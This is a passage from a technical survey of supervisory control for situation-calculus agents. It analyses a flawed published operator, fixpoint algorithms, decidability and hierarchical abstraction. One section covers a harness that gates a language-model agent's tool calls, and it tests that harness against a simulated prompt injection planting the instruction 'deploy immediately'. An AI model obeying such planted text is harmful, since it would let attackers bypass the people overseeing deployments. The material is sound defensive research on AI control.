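CR(δi &Au δs, s)  =  CR(δi & mps(δi, δs, s), s)
```

In the workshop version of the paper, De Giacomo and colleagues describe the operator as realizable, in contrast to set(E). It is closer to a procedure than set(E) because it doesn't need a set of runs as input. But each test still requires checking whether two programs can finish after each of possibly infinitely many sequences.

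### Dead ends further ahead

The test covers only situations that can be reached through uncontrollable actions. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this by inserting a controllable action A4 into their example.

```
A1 | ( A2; A4; (A3 | U1) )
```

No uncontrollable action can come directly after A2, so the test considers only [A2]. A2 passes because the agent could then finish with A4 and A3, which the specification allows. A4 then fails because U1 may follow it. After A2, the agent is therefore left with no action it can perform, and it may not stop.

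The search construct Σ removes dead ends of this kind, so Σ(δi &Au δs) blocks A2 at the start and leaves A1 available. The operator's test is meant to guard against uncontrollable actions, and search is meant to keep the agent from reaching a situation where the test rules out every action.

### Search when the supervisor does not control everything

For agents that sense, Banihashemi and colleagues define an online operator, &onl, with the same structure. It uses online runs and tests an action only if the supervisor knows the action is controllable. The test covers every sequence that is not known to be controllable.

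In the example of the robot with two lifts, one of them faulty, the online operator makes the same decisions as the MPS. It blocks both lifts at first, allows the query because the specification can still finish after either report, and then allows only the working lift.

Ordinary search causes problems here because it allows an action if *some* way to finish remains, which makes sense only for someone who can make all the remaining choices. Suppose we apply it to the plain intersection when the specification can perform an uncontrollable action U but then gets stuck.

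```
δi  =  A; ( C | U )
δs  =  A; ( C | ( U; False? ) )
```

Search allows A because C could follow, then removes U because U leads to a dead end. But no supervisor can remove U, so the agent can still reach a dead end even though the search result appears to have none. Banihashemi and colleagues add that IndiGolog's form of search doesn't deal with sensing or online execution.

They replace it with weak online search, Σʷ(δs, δi), which treats the two kinds of action differently.

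```
Σʷ(δs, δi) can perform a after ā if δs and δi can both perform a, and
    āa ∈ GR(δs)    if K(ā) entails that a is controllable
    āa ∈ GR(δi)    otherwise
```

Weak search may stop when both the agent's program and the specification may stop. For a controllable action, it requires that the specification can still finish. For any other action, it requires only that the agent can still finish. This again assumes that no action occurs after which the agent can't finish. In the example above, weak search allows A and keeps U, so the dead end after U stays visible.

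Weak search relies on controllability to rule out such dead ends. Suppose that δs is online controllable with respect to the agent, that δs has at least one complete run, and that every complete run of δs is also a complete run of the agent. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that weak search then has the following properties.

- Its complete runs are exactly those of δs.
- Its partial runs are exactly the good runs of δs.
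- It is non-blocking.

These results hold, although the proof in Banihashemi's dissertation doesn't quite match the definition. The proof splits actions into exogenous and ordinary ones, while the definition splits them by whether the supervisor knows it can block them. The proof's argument for exogenous actions works for every action that the supervisor may be unable to block. If δs can still finish after ā, and the agent can still finish after ā followed by such an action, controllability implies that δs can also finish after that action.

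So if both use online runs, weak search and ordinary search leave the same runs of a controllable program. They differ only when the program isn't controllable, and then ordinary search hides the problem.

Banihashemi and colleagues apply weak search to the result of the online operator and claim that this reproduces the MPS, including its partial runs.

```
RR( Σʷ(δi &onl δs, δi) )  =  RR( δi & mps )
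```

This depends on the earlier claims that δi &onl δs is always online controllable and that it has the same complete runs as the MPS.

### An action that the test should block

The 2016 paper has an example of its own to show why search is necessary.

```
δi  =  A | ( B; C; ( U1 | ( U2; D ) ) )
δs  =  ( πa. ( a ≠ D )?; a )∗
```

Only U1 and U2 are uncontrollable, and the specification forbids D. All actions are always possible and nothing depends on unknown facts, so online and offline runs are the same.

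The MPS allows only [A]. The agent and the specification also share the complete run [B, C, U1], but the supervisor can't prevent U2 after [B, C], and after U2 the agent can finish only with D, which is forbidden. Banihashemi and colleagues say that the operator lets the agent perform B but then allows no further transition, because U2 could follow C. Search would then block B.

The printed definition gives a different result. After B, the test on C has to cover every uncontrollable sequence that may follow C in the agent program. There are three such sequences, including the empty one.

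| Sequence | How the agent can finish | How the specification can finish | Is there a shared way to finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [B, C] | U1, or U2 and then D | stop, or any actions except D | yes, U1 |
| [B, C, U1] | stop | stop, or any actions except D | yes, stop |
| [B, C, U2] | D | stop, or any actions except D | no |

The test is whether each sequence that is good for the agent is also good for the specification. All three are, because the specification may stop at any time and none of them contains D. So C passes. The test does not use the last column, which would have revealed the problem.

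After C, both programs can perform U1 and then stop, so [B, C, U1] is a complete run of the supervised program. The operator has the complete runs [A] and [B, C, U1], but the MPS has only [A], so the claimed equality fails. Adding a dummy action at the start would not change this, because A and B are controllable and already come before any uncontrollable action.

The same example disproves the claim that the operator always yields a controllable program. [B, C] is a good run of the supervised program because U1 may complete it. The agent could also perform the uncontrollable action U2 after [B, C] and still finish, but the supervised program can't finish after U2 because the specification blocks D.

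Search doesn't help here. Weak search keeps B and C because both lie on the complete run [B, C, U1]. It also keeps U2, because the agent could finish with D. The partial runs therefore include [B, C, U2], after which the agent is stuck, while the MPS has only the partial runs ε and [A]. Ordinary search would remove U2 from the modeled runs, but the real agent could still perform it and get stuck.

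The supervisor still prevents D, but the agent obeys the rule and can't finish its job. It may get stuck partway through something that shouldn't be left unfinished.

The same problem arises in a less artificial example, with the rule that forbids repairs in the domain where the supervisor can't stop objects from breaking. The test on use(o) has to cover [use(o), break(o)]. After this sequence, the agent can finish by repairing the object and discarding it, and the specification can finish by stopping. So the operator allows the use, although the MPS blocks every use. If the object then breaks, the agent can't finish without a forbidden repair.

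The travel planner has the same problem. Suppose it has selected hotels X and Y for the client who must never be booked at X. When the planner is about to show the selection, the test checks what could happen if the client chooses X. The planner could finish by booking X, and the specification could finish by stopping, because the planner has proposed a hotel and hasn't booked X. The operator therefore lets the planner show both hotels, and blocks the booking if the client picks X. The MPS would already have blocked the planner from selecting X.

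In all these cases the supervisor can block the forbidden action, but an uncontrollable action may leave the agent with no other way to finish. The published test works in De Giacomo and colleagues' examples because there the uncontrollable action itself breaks the rule. The test is especially weak for specifications that may stop at any point, because any run that hasn't yet broken the rule counts as a "good run".

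### Where the proof falls short

The 2012 proof has two halves, one for each direction of the equality. To show that the operator allows nothing beyond the MPS, De Giacomo and colleagues set out to prove that the supervised program is controllable. They need the following condition to hold for every good run ā of the supervised program and every uncontrollable action u that may come next.

```
if āu ∈ GR(δi, s)  then  āu ∈ GR(δi &Au δs, s)
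```

Their argument goes like this.

1. The run ā contains a last controllable action, c, because both programs start with a controllable one. Only uncontrollable actions come after c.
2. The operator let c through, so c passed the test.
3. The test covered every uncontrollable sequence that may follow c, including the rest of ā with u added.
4. So if āu is a good run of the agent, it is a good run of the specification.

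The proof ends at step 4, which is correct but shows only that āu ∈ GR(δs, s). The proof needed to show that āu is a good run of the supervised program. In the example, let ā = [B, C] and u = U2. Then c is C, and the argument correctly shows that the specification can finish after [B, C, U2] by stopping, but the agent can't stop there.

A run that is good for two programs is not always good for their intersection. Banihashemi and colleagues repeat the mistaken remark in their shorter 2016 paper that it always is, which would close the gap if it were true. The sequence [B, C, U2] is another counterexample, because the two programs have no ending in common after it. Control theorists call two sets of runs nonconflicting when this can't happen, meaning that every sequence that begins a run in each set also begins a run that belongs to both.

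Banihashemi's 2017 dissertation leaves the operator and the example unchanged and gives fuller proofs. The last line of the relevant proof now states the conclusion the theorem needs, that āu is a good run of the supervised program, but the steps before it still show only that āu is a good run of the specification.

The other half of the proof, which is sound, shows that the operator keeps every run of the MPS. Suppose the agent has performed part of a run in the MPS, and a controllable action a comes next in that run. By controllability, if an uncontrollable sequence may follow a and the agent could still finish after it, then the actions up to that point form the beginning of a run in the MPS. Every run in the MPS belongs to the specification, so a passes the test. The published operator can therefore err only by permitting too much.

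### The claim that no controllable specification allows more

The same example also affects the theorem about the MPS. In both the 2012 and 2016 versions, the theorem's maximality clause compares the MPS with every controllable specification δ̂ whose runs are all allowed by the original specification.

```
if    δ̂ is controllable with respect to δi   and   CR(δi & δ̂) ⊆ CR(δi & δs)
then  CR(δi & δ̂) ⊆ CR(δi & mps)
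```

Let δ̂ be δs, the specification that forbids only D. It is controllable because D is a controllable action and the specification can stop after any sequence without D. The second condition holds trivially. The MPS would then have to contain both [A] and [B, C, U1], but it contains only [A].

The proof treats the runs of δ̂ as one of the sets whose union forms the MPS. The runs of δs can't be one of these sets, because they include every sequence without D, and most of those aren't runs of the agent. If we keep only the agent's runs, we get [A] and [B, C, U1]. This set is no longer controllable, because it lacks [B, C, U2], which made the test succeed before.

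The clause becomes true if one requires the set CR(δi & δ̂), rather than the program δ̂, to be controllable. Control theorists usually pose the question this way too. *Maximally Permissive Coordination Supervisory Control* (2014) applies the test to K, the set of complete runs that the supervised system should have. A supervisor that never gets stuck can achieve exactly K if and only if three conditions hold: K is controllable; the supervisor can observe enough to make the right decisions; and whenever the system may stop partway through a run in K, the shorter run is also in K.

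Agent supervision meets the condition on what the supervisor can see. It doesn't impose the condition on stopping, because the specification may restrict when the agent stops. In the example, K would be the set containing [A] and [B, C, U1]. K is not controllable, because the uncontrollable action U2 can follow [B, C] and no sequence in K starts with [B, C, U2].

### Testing against the intersection

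The table for action C suggests that it is better to test whether the agent and the specification can finish together than whether the specification can finish on its own.

```
if aū ∈ GR(δi, s)  then  aū ∈ GR(δi & δs, s)
```

C now fails, because [B, C, U2] has no shared ending. The agent may still perform B, but search finds that the agent can't finish afterwards, so it blocks B too. Banihashemi and colleagues describe this behaviour.

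| Method | Complete runs | Where the agent can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| MPS | [A] | nowhere |
| Published test | [A] and [B, C, U1] | after [B, C, U2] |
| Published test with weak search | [A] and [B, C, U1] | after [B, C, U2] |
| Intersection test | [A] | after [B] |
| Intersection test with weak search | [A] | nowhere |

The new test also gives the right answers in the other two cases. When the rule forbids repairs, the test blocks every use, because once an object breaks, the agent cannot finish in a way the rule allows. In the travel case, the test keeps the planner from showing a selection that contains hotel X. A planner that has selected X then cannot finish, so search prevents the selection.

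The intersection needs to appear in the conclusion of the test. The workshop version of the 2012 paper defines controllability with the good runs of δi & δs in the premise, but still uses only the good runs of δs in the conclusion. That definition accepts the specification in the example, as the later one does.

The stricter test keeps every run that the published one rightly allows. The sound half of the 2012 proof already shows that the sequences in question are good runs of δi & δs, and only then weakens this to good runs of δs. The stricter test also improves the faulty half, because step 4 now gives a good run of δi & δs. But this half needs a good run of the supervised program, which is a slightly stronger requirement. If every shared ending passes through a controllable action that the operator will later rule out, one has to repeat the test on the runs that remain.

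The published operator is correct without changes when the agent and the specification may both stop at any time. Every sequence that both can perform is then already a complete run of both, so a shared ending always exists, which closes the gap in the proof.

De Giacomo and colleagues discuss this class at the end of the 2012 paper, for agents that act without first searching for a way to finish. They propose a construct, cl(δ), that lets a program stop anywhere. But they equate programs that may stop anywhere with programs whose partial runs can all be finished, and these aren't the same. The agent in the example can finish every partial run, yet the operator still fails.

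If the agent may stop anywhere, [B, C, U2] counts as a complete run, so a correct supervisor can allow B and C and block only D. Whether stopping anywhere is acceptable depends on the task. If a travel planner stops after the client has chosen hotel X, for example, someone must tell the client that nothing has been booked.

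## When can the least restrictive supervisor be computed?

Testing an action against the intersection of agent and specification is better than the published test, but a single pass can still allow an action that causes trouble several steps later. The remedy is to repeat the test on the remaining runs. If the agent and specification together have finitely many configurations, this process eventually ends and produces the maximally permissive supervisor (MPS). Control theorists have computed supervisors this way since the 1980s.

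### Removing configurations until nothing changes

A configuration here consists of what remains of the agent program, what remains of the specification, and which fluents are currently true. Unlike the configurations of online agents, it leaves out past actions, so different histories can lead to the same configuration.

```
Start with every configuration the agent can reach.
Repeat
    1. Remove each configuration from which the agent cannot get to a point
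       where both programs may stop without passing through removed ones.
    2. Remove each configuration from which an uncontrollable action
       leads to a removed one.
until neither step removes anything.
```

If the agent breaks the specification, nothing that follows can satisfy it, so step 1 removes the resulting configuration in the first round. When the algorithm finishes, the supervisor allows a controllable action exactly when it leads to a remaining configuration. If the algorithm has removed the initial configuration, the MPS is empty.

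The 2012 definition of controllability ignores uncontrollable actions after which the agent can't finish. To compute exactly the MPS under this definition, one first deletes every configuration from which the agent couldn't finish even without a supervisor. Otherwise, the algorithm computes the MPS under the stricter, classical definition. The algorithm also works when an action is controllable in some situations but not in others, as long as this depends only on the fluents.

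Take the agent program

```
a; ( ( u1; d; ( e | u3 ) )  |  u2 )
```

where u1, u2 and u3 are uncontrollable and the specification permits everything except u3. All actions are always possible. Agent and specification share two complete runs, [a, u2] and [a, u1, d, e]. Both end in the same configuration, called "finished" in the table.

| Round | Step 1 removes | Step 2 removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
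| 1 | [a, u1, d, u3], which breaks the rule | [a, u1, d], because u3 may follow | start, [a], [a, u1], finished |
| 2 | [a, u1], because only d could follow | [a], because u1 may follow | start, finished |
| 3 | start, because only a could follow | nothing | finished |
| 4 | nothing | nothing | finished |

The finished configuration remains, but it is no longer reachable from the initial one. The MPS is therefore set(∅), which means the agent should not be started.

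The supervision operator wrongly allows a here, even under the stricter test against the intersection. It checks whether the agent and specification can still finish together if u1, u2 or nothing happens before the next controllable action. They can in each case, and after u1 they do so through d and e. But if u1 does occur, the operator then blocks d because u3 could follow it, and the agent can neither continue nor stop. Weak search doesn't help, because it keeps a to preserve [a, u2] and cannot remove u1.

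A second pass over the remaining runs would catch the mistake. Only [a, u2] is left after the first pass, so [a, u1] no longer has an ending. But two passes aren't always enough either. If P is the program above, then

```
b; ( ( u1; P )  |  u2 )
```

needs one more, and one can go on wrapping programs in this way. No fixed number of passes works for every program.

Computing the supervisor takes a moderate amount of computation if there are few configurations. In each round, the algorithm checks every possible step from every configuration, and there can't be many more rounds than configurations. Gu and Zhu, who use the same algorithm for language-model agents, bound the running time by the number of states squared times the number of transitions.

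### How many configurations?

De Giacomo and colleagues observed in 2012 that ConGolog programs have finitely many configurations if there are finitely many objects. A choice πx is then a branch with one option per object, and a loop keeps returning to the same remaining programs.

Even a finite number of configurations can be very large. In the toy domain with n objects, any subset of the objects may still be available between two picks, which gives 2ⁿ configurations. While the agent is handling an object, that object is in one of three conditions (just used, broken or just repaired), which adds 3n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ configurations. For 20 objects the total is about 32.5 million, not counting any extra state needed to track the specification.

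Most of these differ only in the identities of the objects. If the rule treats all objects alike, the supervisor only needs to track how many are left and what state the current one is in. That makes 21 configurations between picks and 60 during handling, or 81 in total.

### Infinitely many objects

With infinitely many objects, the elimination may never reach the start even though no choice is safe. This happens, for example, when an agent chooses any natural number n and then goes through n layers like the one above.

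```
πn. choose(n);  a;  ( (Left > 0)?; u1; a )∗;
( ( (Left > 0)?; u2 )  |  ( (Left = 0)?; ( e | u3 ) ) )
```

Here choose(n) sets the counter Left to n, and each u1 lowers it by one. The specification again forbids u3. In round n + 2, the algorithm removes the configuration reached by choose(n). After any finite number of rounds, the configurations for larger values of n remain, so the initial configuration remains too. But each configuration reached by choose(n) is eventually removed, so the MPS is empty.

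No algorithm can handle all such cases. Even if the supervisor can block every action, the MPS is non-empty only if the agent and the specification can finish together. A program with unlimited counters can simulate any computation, so an algorithm that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem.

*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* restores decidability for a related problem by imposing three restrictions. The logic may use only two variables, although counting is allowed. The axioms that determine which objects an action affects may not make fluents depend on one another in a circle. The program may pick from only finitely many objects, so it can mention only finitely many specific actions. Lifting any one of these restrictions makes even checking a given program undecidable.

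The last restriction is a serious drawback for supervision, because picking from infinitely many objects was one of the reasons not to use finite automata.

### Bounded action theories

The theory can also be limited in a way that keeps the infinite supply of objects. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) defines a theory as bounded if, in every situation the agent can reach, each fluent holds for at most a fixed number of objects or combinations of objects. Its example is a warehouse with k storage places and a shipping dock, each with room for one item. Any of infinitely many items may arrive, and an unlimited number may pass through over time, but the warehouse never holds more than k + 1 at once.

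At any moment, then, only a limited number of objects have any properties, and the rest are interchangeable. Two situations that differ only in which objects have which properties can be treated as one, as in the reduction from 32.5 million to 81. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi prove that this yields a finite system that satisfies the same formulas of a first-order version of the μ-calculus as the infinite one. (The μ-calculus is a temporal logic that can define sets of states by repeated elimination or addition.) Checking such a formula is therefore decidable, but it is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

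The counter above isn't bounded. The value of Left is a single fact, but the theory must also include the facts that 1 follows 0, that 2 follows 1, and so on without end.

The toy domain isn't bounded either, because infinitely many objects are available at the start. Recording the discarded objects instead doesn't help, since their number grows without limit. One could make the theory bounded by recording only the object that the agent is handling and forgetting it after the discard, but a discarded object could then turn up again. The rule "at most one break before the object is discarded" can still be expressed this way, but "never use a discarded object" can't, because the theory no longer records which objects were discarded.

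A cruder method is to make any action that would exceed the limit impossible. In one example, a phone can't take another photo when its memory is full. This is fine for photos but risky for uncontrollable actions, since a customer can still send a 101st request even if an axiom makes it impossible in the model.

The agent program causes a further difficulty. After an object o breaks, the remaining program mentions repair(o), so there can be infinitely many remaining programs even if the fluents are bounded. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories*, solve this by keeping the chosen objects in a separate list, which is never longer than the number of variables in the program. They prove that verifying μ-calculus properties of ConGolog programs over bounded theories is decidable. They also show how to build a situation-determined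 program into the action theory, which is convenient because supervision uses only such programs.

### From checking a program to finding a supervisor

Verification means checking whether a given program has some property, which is a different problem from finding a supervisor. Banihashemi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that finding a supervisor "should also be possible" over bounded theories, but they gave no proof.

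There is a good reason to expect that they are right. The μ-calculus can describe the configurations that survive the elimination.

```
νX. (  every uncontrollable action leads into X
       ∧  μY. ( X ∧ ( Final ∨ some action leads into Y ) )  )
```

The symbol ν stands for the largest set that satisfies the description and μ for the smallest. The part after μY selects the configurations in X from which the agent can finish without leaving X, which is step 1 of the algorithm. The other condition is step 2. So the MPS is non-empty exactly when the starting configuration satisfies the formula. At run time, the supervisor could answer each request by checking whether the action would lead to a configuration that satisfies the formula.

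A full proof would have to encode both programs in one bounded theory, keep tracking the agent after it violates the specification, and add a fluent that records whether the latest action was uncontrollable. None of these steps looks hard, but someone has to check them.

This argument covers only offline supervision. For an agent that senses, a configuration must also include what the agent knows. *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, studies agents that have incomplete information and decide based on their beliefs, again with a limit on how many objects each fluent holds for. That seems the natural starting point for the online MPS.

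### Supervising a language model's tool calls

Gu and Zhu avoid infinite domains. In their 2026 harness for language-model agents, the supervisor works on a Petri net, which has places that hold marks and transitions that use up marks in some places and add them in others. A transition can occur only if the marks it needs are there. For instance, an approval is a mark that a deployment uses up, so the agent can't use the same approval twice.

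The agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable, while incoming messages, tool results, human decisions and incidents are uncontrollable. The harness executes a proposed call only if the call corresponds to a transition in the net, a separate validator accepts its arguments, the necessary marks are present, and the supervisor permits it.

To find the supervisor, Gu and Zhu first remove the forbidden states and every state from which uncontrollable transitions can lead to one. This is enough for safety, but a supervisor that refuses everything is also safe, so they also remove states from which the task can't end. They alternate the two removals until nothing changes and call the remaining set of states the joint fixed point. A supervisor that is safe and always leaves a way to finish the task exists exactly when the initial state is in this set.

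For the agent that deploys software patches but must not publish during a freeze, they computed supervisors for five designs.

| Design | Reachable states | Safe states | States in the joint fixed point | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor can halt a rollout; freezes never end | 27 | 26 | 22 | no |
| The same, with a way to abort a rollout | 28 | 27 | 25 | no |
| The same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | yes |
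| The same, but nobody can halt a rollout | 30 | 26 | 24 | no |
| Rollout in two phases, with a separate publishing step | 32 | 30 | 30 | yes |

The two designs with 30 reachable states differ only in whether the supervisor can stop a rollout from completing. If the modeller wrongly assumes that it can, the algorithm returns a supervisor that appears to deploy safely. The algorithm cannot detect this error because it takes the set of controllable actions as an input.

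When nobody can halt a rollout, the 24 states in the table depend on the supervisor being able to block the human's approval. If approvals and test verdicts are also uncontrollable, the joint fixed point shrinks to the six states in which the task is already over, as happened with the agent that starts with a.

Gu and Zhu also simulated a prompt-injection attack, in which an attacker hides the instruction to deploy immediately in text that the agent reads. A script stood in for the language model. It followed the hidden instruction with a probability between 0 and 0.5. When it didn't, it proposed a legitimate step too early with probability 0.15, and otherwise proposed the correct next step. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

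Without any check, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment even when there was no attack, because the script sometimes requested deployment too early. A classifier for malicious requests did no better in that case, since the early requests weren't malicious. With the harness, there were no unauthorised deployments at any attack rate, and the script completed every task. However, the harness refused about 1.5 harmless but early proposals per episode.

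These results are weak evidence about the supervisor itself. The net doesn't allow a rollout without an approval mark, so there would have been none under any supervisor. Completing every task is also easier for a script, which goes on to the next step after a refusal, than for a real model, which might give up or repeat the same request.

**Refusals can lead to extra model calls.** In the situation calculus, a blocked action just doesn't happen. A language model may propose it again, and each attempt takes another call. Gu and Zhu show that the MPS can then be a poor choice. Suppose that after the tests but before the security scan, the agent asks for deployment with probability 0.9 at each attempt. These requests add about 4.4 refusals per run on average under the MPS, but only about 1.2 under a stricter supervisor that requires the scan to be done first. At probability 0.98, the figures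 are 24.4 and 1.2. The stricter supervisor adds fewer refusals on average once the probability exceeds 43/60, or about 0.72.

Both supervisors are equally safe, so the one that forbids least isn't always the one that gets in the agent's way least.

### What the finite model leaves out

The net can be finite only because it ignores most of what the agent reads and writes. For example, it represents an email by a category and leaves out the full text. An approval can carry a digest, a kind of fingerprint, of the patch it applies to, but the algorithm then needs a separate place for every possible digest. Gu and Zhu note that expanding the net this way can make it exponentially larger, and that the number of reachable states can be exponentially larger again.

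A first-order theory needs only one fluent, Approved(x), for every patch anyone might write. It can also express rules relating objects, such as "nobody approves a patch they wrote themselves", without listing the people and patches. When the net can't express a condition, Gu and Zhu leave it to the validator, which their proofs don't cover. Their supervisor always sees the complete state of the net, whereas a situation-calculus theory can leave facts open until the agent senses them.

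The net can enforce the rule "never more deployments than approvals" for any number of approvals, using a single place that holds the unused ones. An ordinary finite automaton would need a limit fixed in advance. The net's structure guarantees the rule without any search through its states, but it doesn't ensure that the agent can finish. For that, Gu and Zhu still need the joint fixed point and therefore a finite number of states.

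### Implementations

Neither the 2012 paper nor *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus* reports an implementation. In 2012, De Giacomo and colleagues sketched one for finite domains but left it for future work. It would translate the ConGolog programs into finite-state machines, run the control-theory algorithm, and translate the result back into a program. The agent would then need no search while it runs.

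The closest working software described in this literature solves a related problem. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* extends a Golog interpreter called vergo, which uses a theorem prover to reason about the axioms. Given a program with uncontrollable actions and a goal in temporal logic, the extended interpreter looks for a policy that achieves the goal whatever the environment does. Like a supervisor, the policy returns a set of allowed actions that always includes the uncontrollable ones. But the algorithm stops at the first policy that works, which is not guaranteed to be the least restrictive.

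The experiments ran on a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory. In one domain, a robot collects dirty dishes that people may leave in any room at any time. In the other, a robot moves boxes that it may drop. It doesn't know how many objects are in the boxes or which are fragile.

| Task | States in the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 room, 1 dish | 22 | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 room, 2 dishes | 150 | 155 seconds |
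| 3 rooms, 1 dish | 483 | 31 minutes |
| 2 rooms, 2 dishes | – | stopped after 2 hours |
| 1 box | 162 | 12 seconds |
| 2 boxes | 7,584 | 3.7 hours |
| 3 boxes | – | stopped after 4 hours |

A model with 7,584 states is very small for finite-state tools. Much of the effort goes into logical reasoning, because each state represents infinitely many possible worlds and the prover has to determine which conditions hold in all of them.

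Hofmann and Lakemeyer (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains with Metric Temporal Constraints*, synthesize controllers for robots whose hardware imposes timing constraints. They assume a finite domain and a fully known initial state, which lets them turn the Golog program into a timed automaton (a finite automaton with clocks) and apply existing synthesis methods. The controller inserts the extra actions the hardware needs and preserves the effects of the original program. This controller is also built to satisfy constraints, and they do not claim it is the least restrictive.

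In the box experiments, vergo works through every order in which the robot can move the boxes, even though the order makes no difference to the goal. Its developers suggest improving it by detecting such symmetries. Exploiting symmetry in the same way reduces the toy domain with 20 objects to 81 configurations.

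## Can a complex agent be supervised through a simpler model?

Finding a policy for a robot with just two boxes took hours, so it helps to use a model that leaves out whatever a rule doesn't depend on. If the rule is that a parcel must not arrive late, for example, it may not matter which of two parallel roads the driver takes. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) first computes the supervisor for a simplified model of the agent, then fills in the details.

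Two basic action theories describe the agent, one high-level and one low-level. A refinement mapping connects them by assigning a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fluent.

### One delivery at two levels

In their example, an agent has to take shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café.

```
warehouse --i--> L1 --a--> L2 --b1 or b2--> café
                 L1 --c--> L3 --d---------> café
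```

At the low level, the agent takes one road at a time. Shipments can use road b2 only at night, which is when this one travels. At the café, the agent unloads the shipment and gets a signature. While the shipment is at L3, bad weather or road maintenance may delay it, and these two delays are the only actions the supervisor can't block.

The high-level theory has just three types of action: taking a route, delivering and being delayed. The mapping below omits the shipment's number and the place names.

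```
High-level action      Low-level program
  route A                i; a
  route B                b1 | b2
  route C                i; c
  route D                d
  deliver                unload; getSignature
  delay                  delayWeather | delayMaintenance

High-level fluent      Low-level formula
  Delivered              Unloaded ∧ Signed
  Delayed                DelayedWeather ∨ DelayedMaintenance
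  Priority               ExpressSameDay ∨ ExpressTwoDays
```

A low-level action sequence that carries out a high-level action is called a refinement of that action. For example, [b1] and [b2] are the two refinements of route B.

Routes A and C both begin with road i, so a plain branch between their programs would not be situation-determined. Banihashemi and colleagues add a construct that keeps each program until an action rules it out, so both a and c are still possible after i.

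They also require that one can recover the high-level actions from the low-level ones. A complete refinement of one action must not also be a complete or partial refinement of another, and it must not be the start of a longer refinement of the same action. Every refinement must contain at least one low-level action. The sequence [i, a, b1] then corresponds only to route A followed by route B.

Finally, they assume that the low-level agent performs only refinements of high-level actions, one after another. The high-level agent may perform any possible sequence of actions. To supervise a particular agent program, one first has to build it into the action theories.

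### Keeping the two models in step

A bisimulation pairs high-level situations with low-level ones, starting with the two initial situations. Every pair must meet three conditions.

1. Each high-level fluent is true in the high-level situation exactly when its formula is true in the low-level one.
2. If a high-level action is possible, its program can run to completion at the low level, and the two resulting situations form another pair.
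3. Whenever the program of a high-level action can run to completion, the action is possible at the high level, and the two resulting situations again form a pair.

A high-level theory is a sound abstraction of a low-level theory if every model of the low-level theory has a bisimilar model of the high-level one. (A model is one complete way the world could be, given the axioms.) In their general theory of abstraction, Banihashemi and colleagues prove that if such a high-level theory entails that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves a goal, the low-level theory entails that some refinement of the sequence is possible and achieves the translated goal.

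One can also refine a plan one action at a time without backtracking, because all refinements of a high-level sequence have the same effects on the high-level fluents and leave the same high-level actions possible. For example, whether the truck takes b1 or b2, it ends up at the café and the agent can deliver.

Suppose b2 were so rough that it damaged the cargo, and the high-level theory had a fluent for damage. Route B would then have two possible outcomes, but an action in a basic action theory has only one. The modeller would have to drop the fluent or split route B into two actions.

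To show that an abstraction is sound, one has to prove three things from the low-level axioms. First, the translated initial facts hold. Second, after any sequence of refinements, the translated precondition of each high-level action holds exactly when its program can run. Third, the translated successor state axioms describe what the programs change.

### Supervising the delivery

The agent must eventually deliver the shipment, and a priority shipment must never be delayed. Shipment 123 is two-day express, so it has priority.

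At the high level, route C leads to L3, where a delay may follow that nobody can prevent. The maximally permissive supervisor (MPS) therefore blocks route C. This leaves one complete run (route A, route B, deliver), which two low-level runs refine.

```
[i, a, b1, unload, getSignature]
[i, a, b2, unload, getSignature]
```

These are also the complete runs that Banihashemi and colleagues give for the low-level MPS. Its decisions along the way are as follows.

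| Low-level actions so far | High-level actions completed | Possible next | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | i | i |
| i | none | a or c | a |
| i, a | route A | b1 or b2 | both |
| i, a, b1 | routes A and B | unload | unload |
| i, a, b1, unload | routes A and B | getSignature | getSignature |

The high-level supervisor blocks route C from the start, but the low-level supervisor has to allow the first road of that route and intervenes only at L1.

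The printed axioms allow more runs than these. The agent can deliver the same shipment again, so [route A, route B, deliver, deliver] also obeys the rule, as does any longer run of this kind. The published lists are correct if one adds the precondition that the agent hasn't yet delivered the shipment, with matching preconditions for unloading and signing.

### When the low level cannot do what the high level allows

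An abstraction can be sound and still mislead a supervisor. Banihashemi and colleagues give an example with three high-level actions, all controllable in the high-level theory.

```
α  →  a; u1          β  →  a; u2          γ  →  b
```

At the low level, a and b are controllable, while u1 and u2 are not. Suppose the specification allows only α. The high-level supervisor blocks β and γ. The low-level supervisor would have to allow a to permit α, but u2 may then follow and complete β. It must therefore allow both α and β or neither.

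For instance, action a might be handing a parcel to a courier, who then delivers it in the morning (u1) or in the evening (u2). If the high-level actions are "morning delivery" and "evening delivery", a supervisor in the high-level model can require morning delivery, but a supervisor of the actual agent can't control when the courier delivers.

Marking α and β as uncontrollable doesn't help, because the high-level supervisor could then never block them, while the low-level supervisor can block both by blocking a. No labelling of the three actions as controllable or uncontrollable matches what the low-level supervisor can enforce. Soundness guarantees that the agent can carry out some refinement of α, but not that the supervisor can ensure this refinement happens rather than a refinement of β.

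To exclude such cases, Banihashemi and colleagues assume local controllability, which requires the following to hold after every possible sequence of high-level actions and every refinement of it.

- **(a)** A set of possible high-level actions is controllable if and only if some controllable set of low-level sequences refines exactly those actions.
- **(b)** The supervisor can keep the agent from doing anything more at the high level if and only if it can do so at the low level.

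At L3, for example, the agent can take route D or be delayed. The high-level supervisor can allow both, only the delay, or nothing, since the empty set always counts as controllable. The controllable sets at the low level are {d, delayWeather, delayMaintenance}, the two delays alone, and the empty set, so the two levels match. Neither supervisor can make the agent stop at L3, because a delay may still occur.

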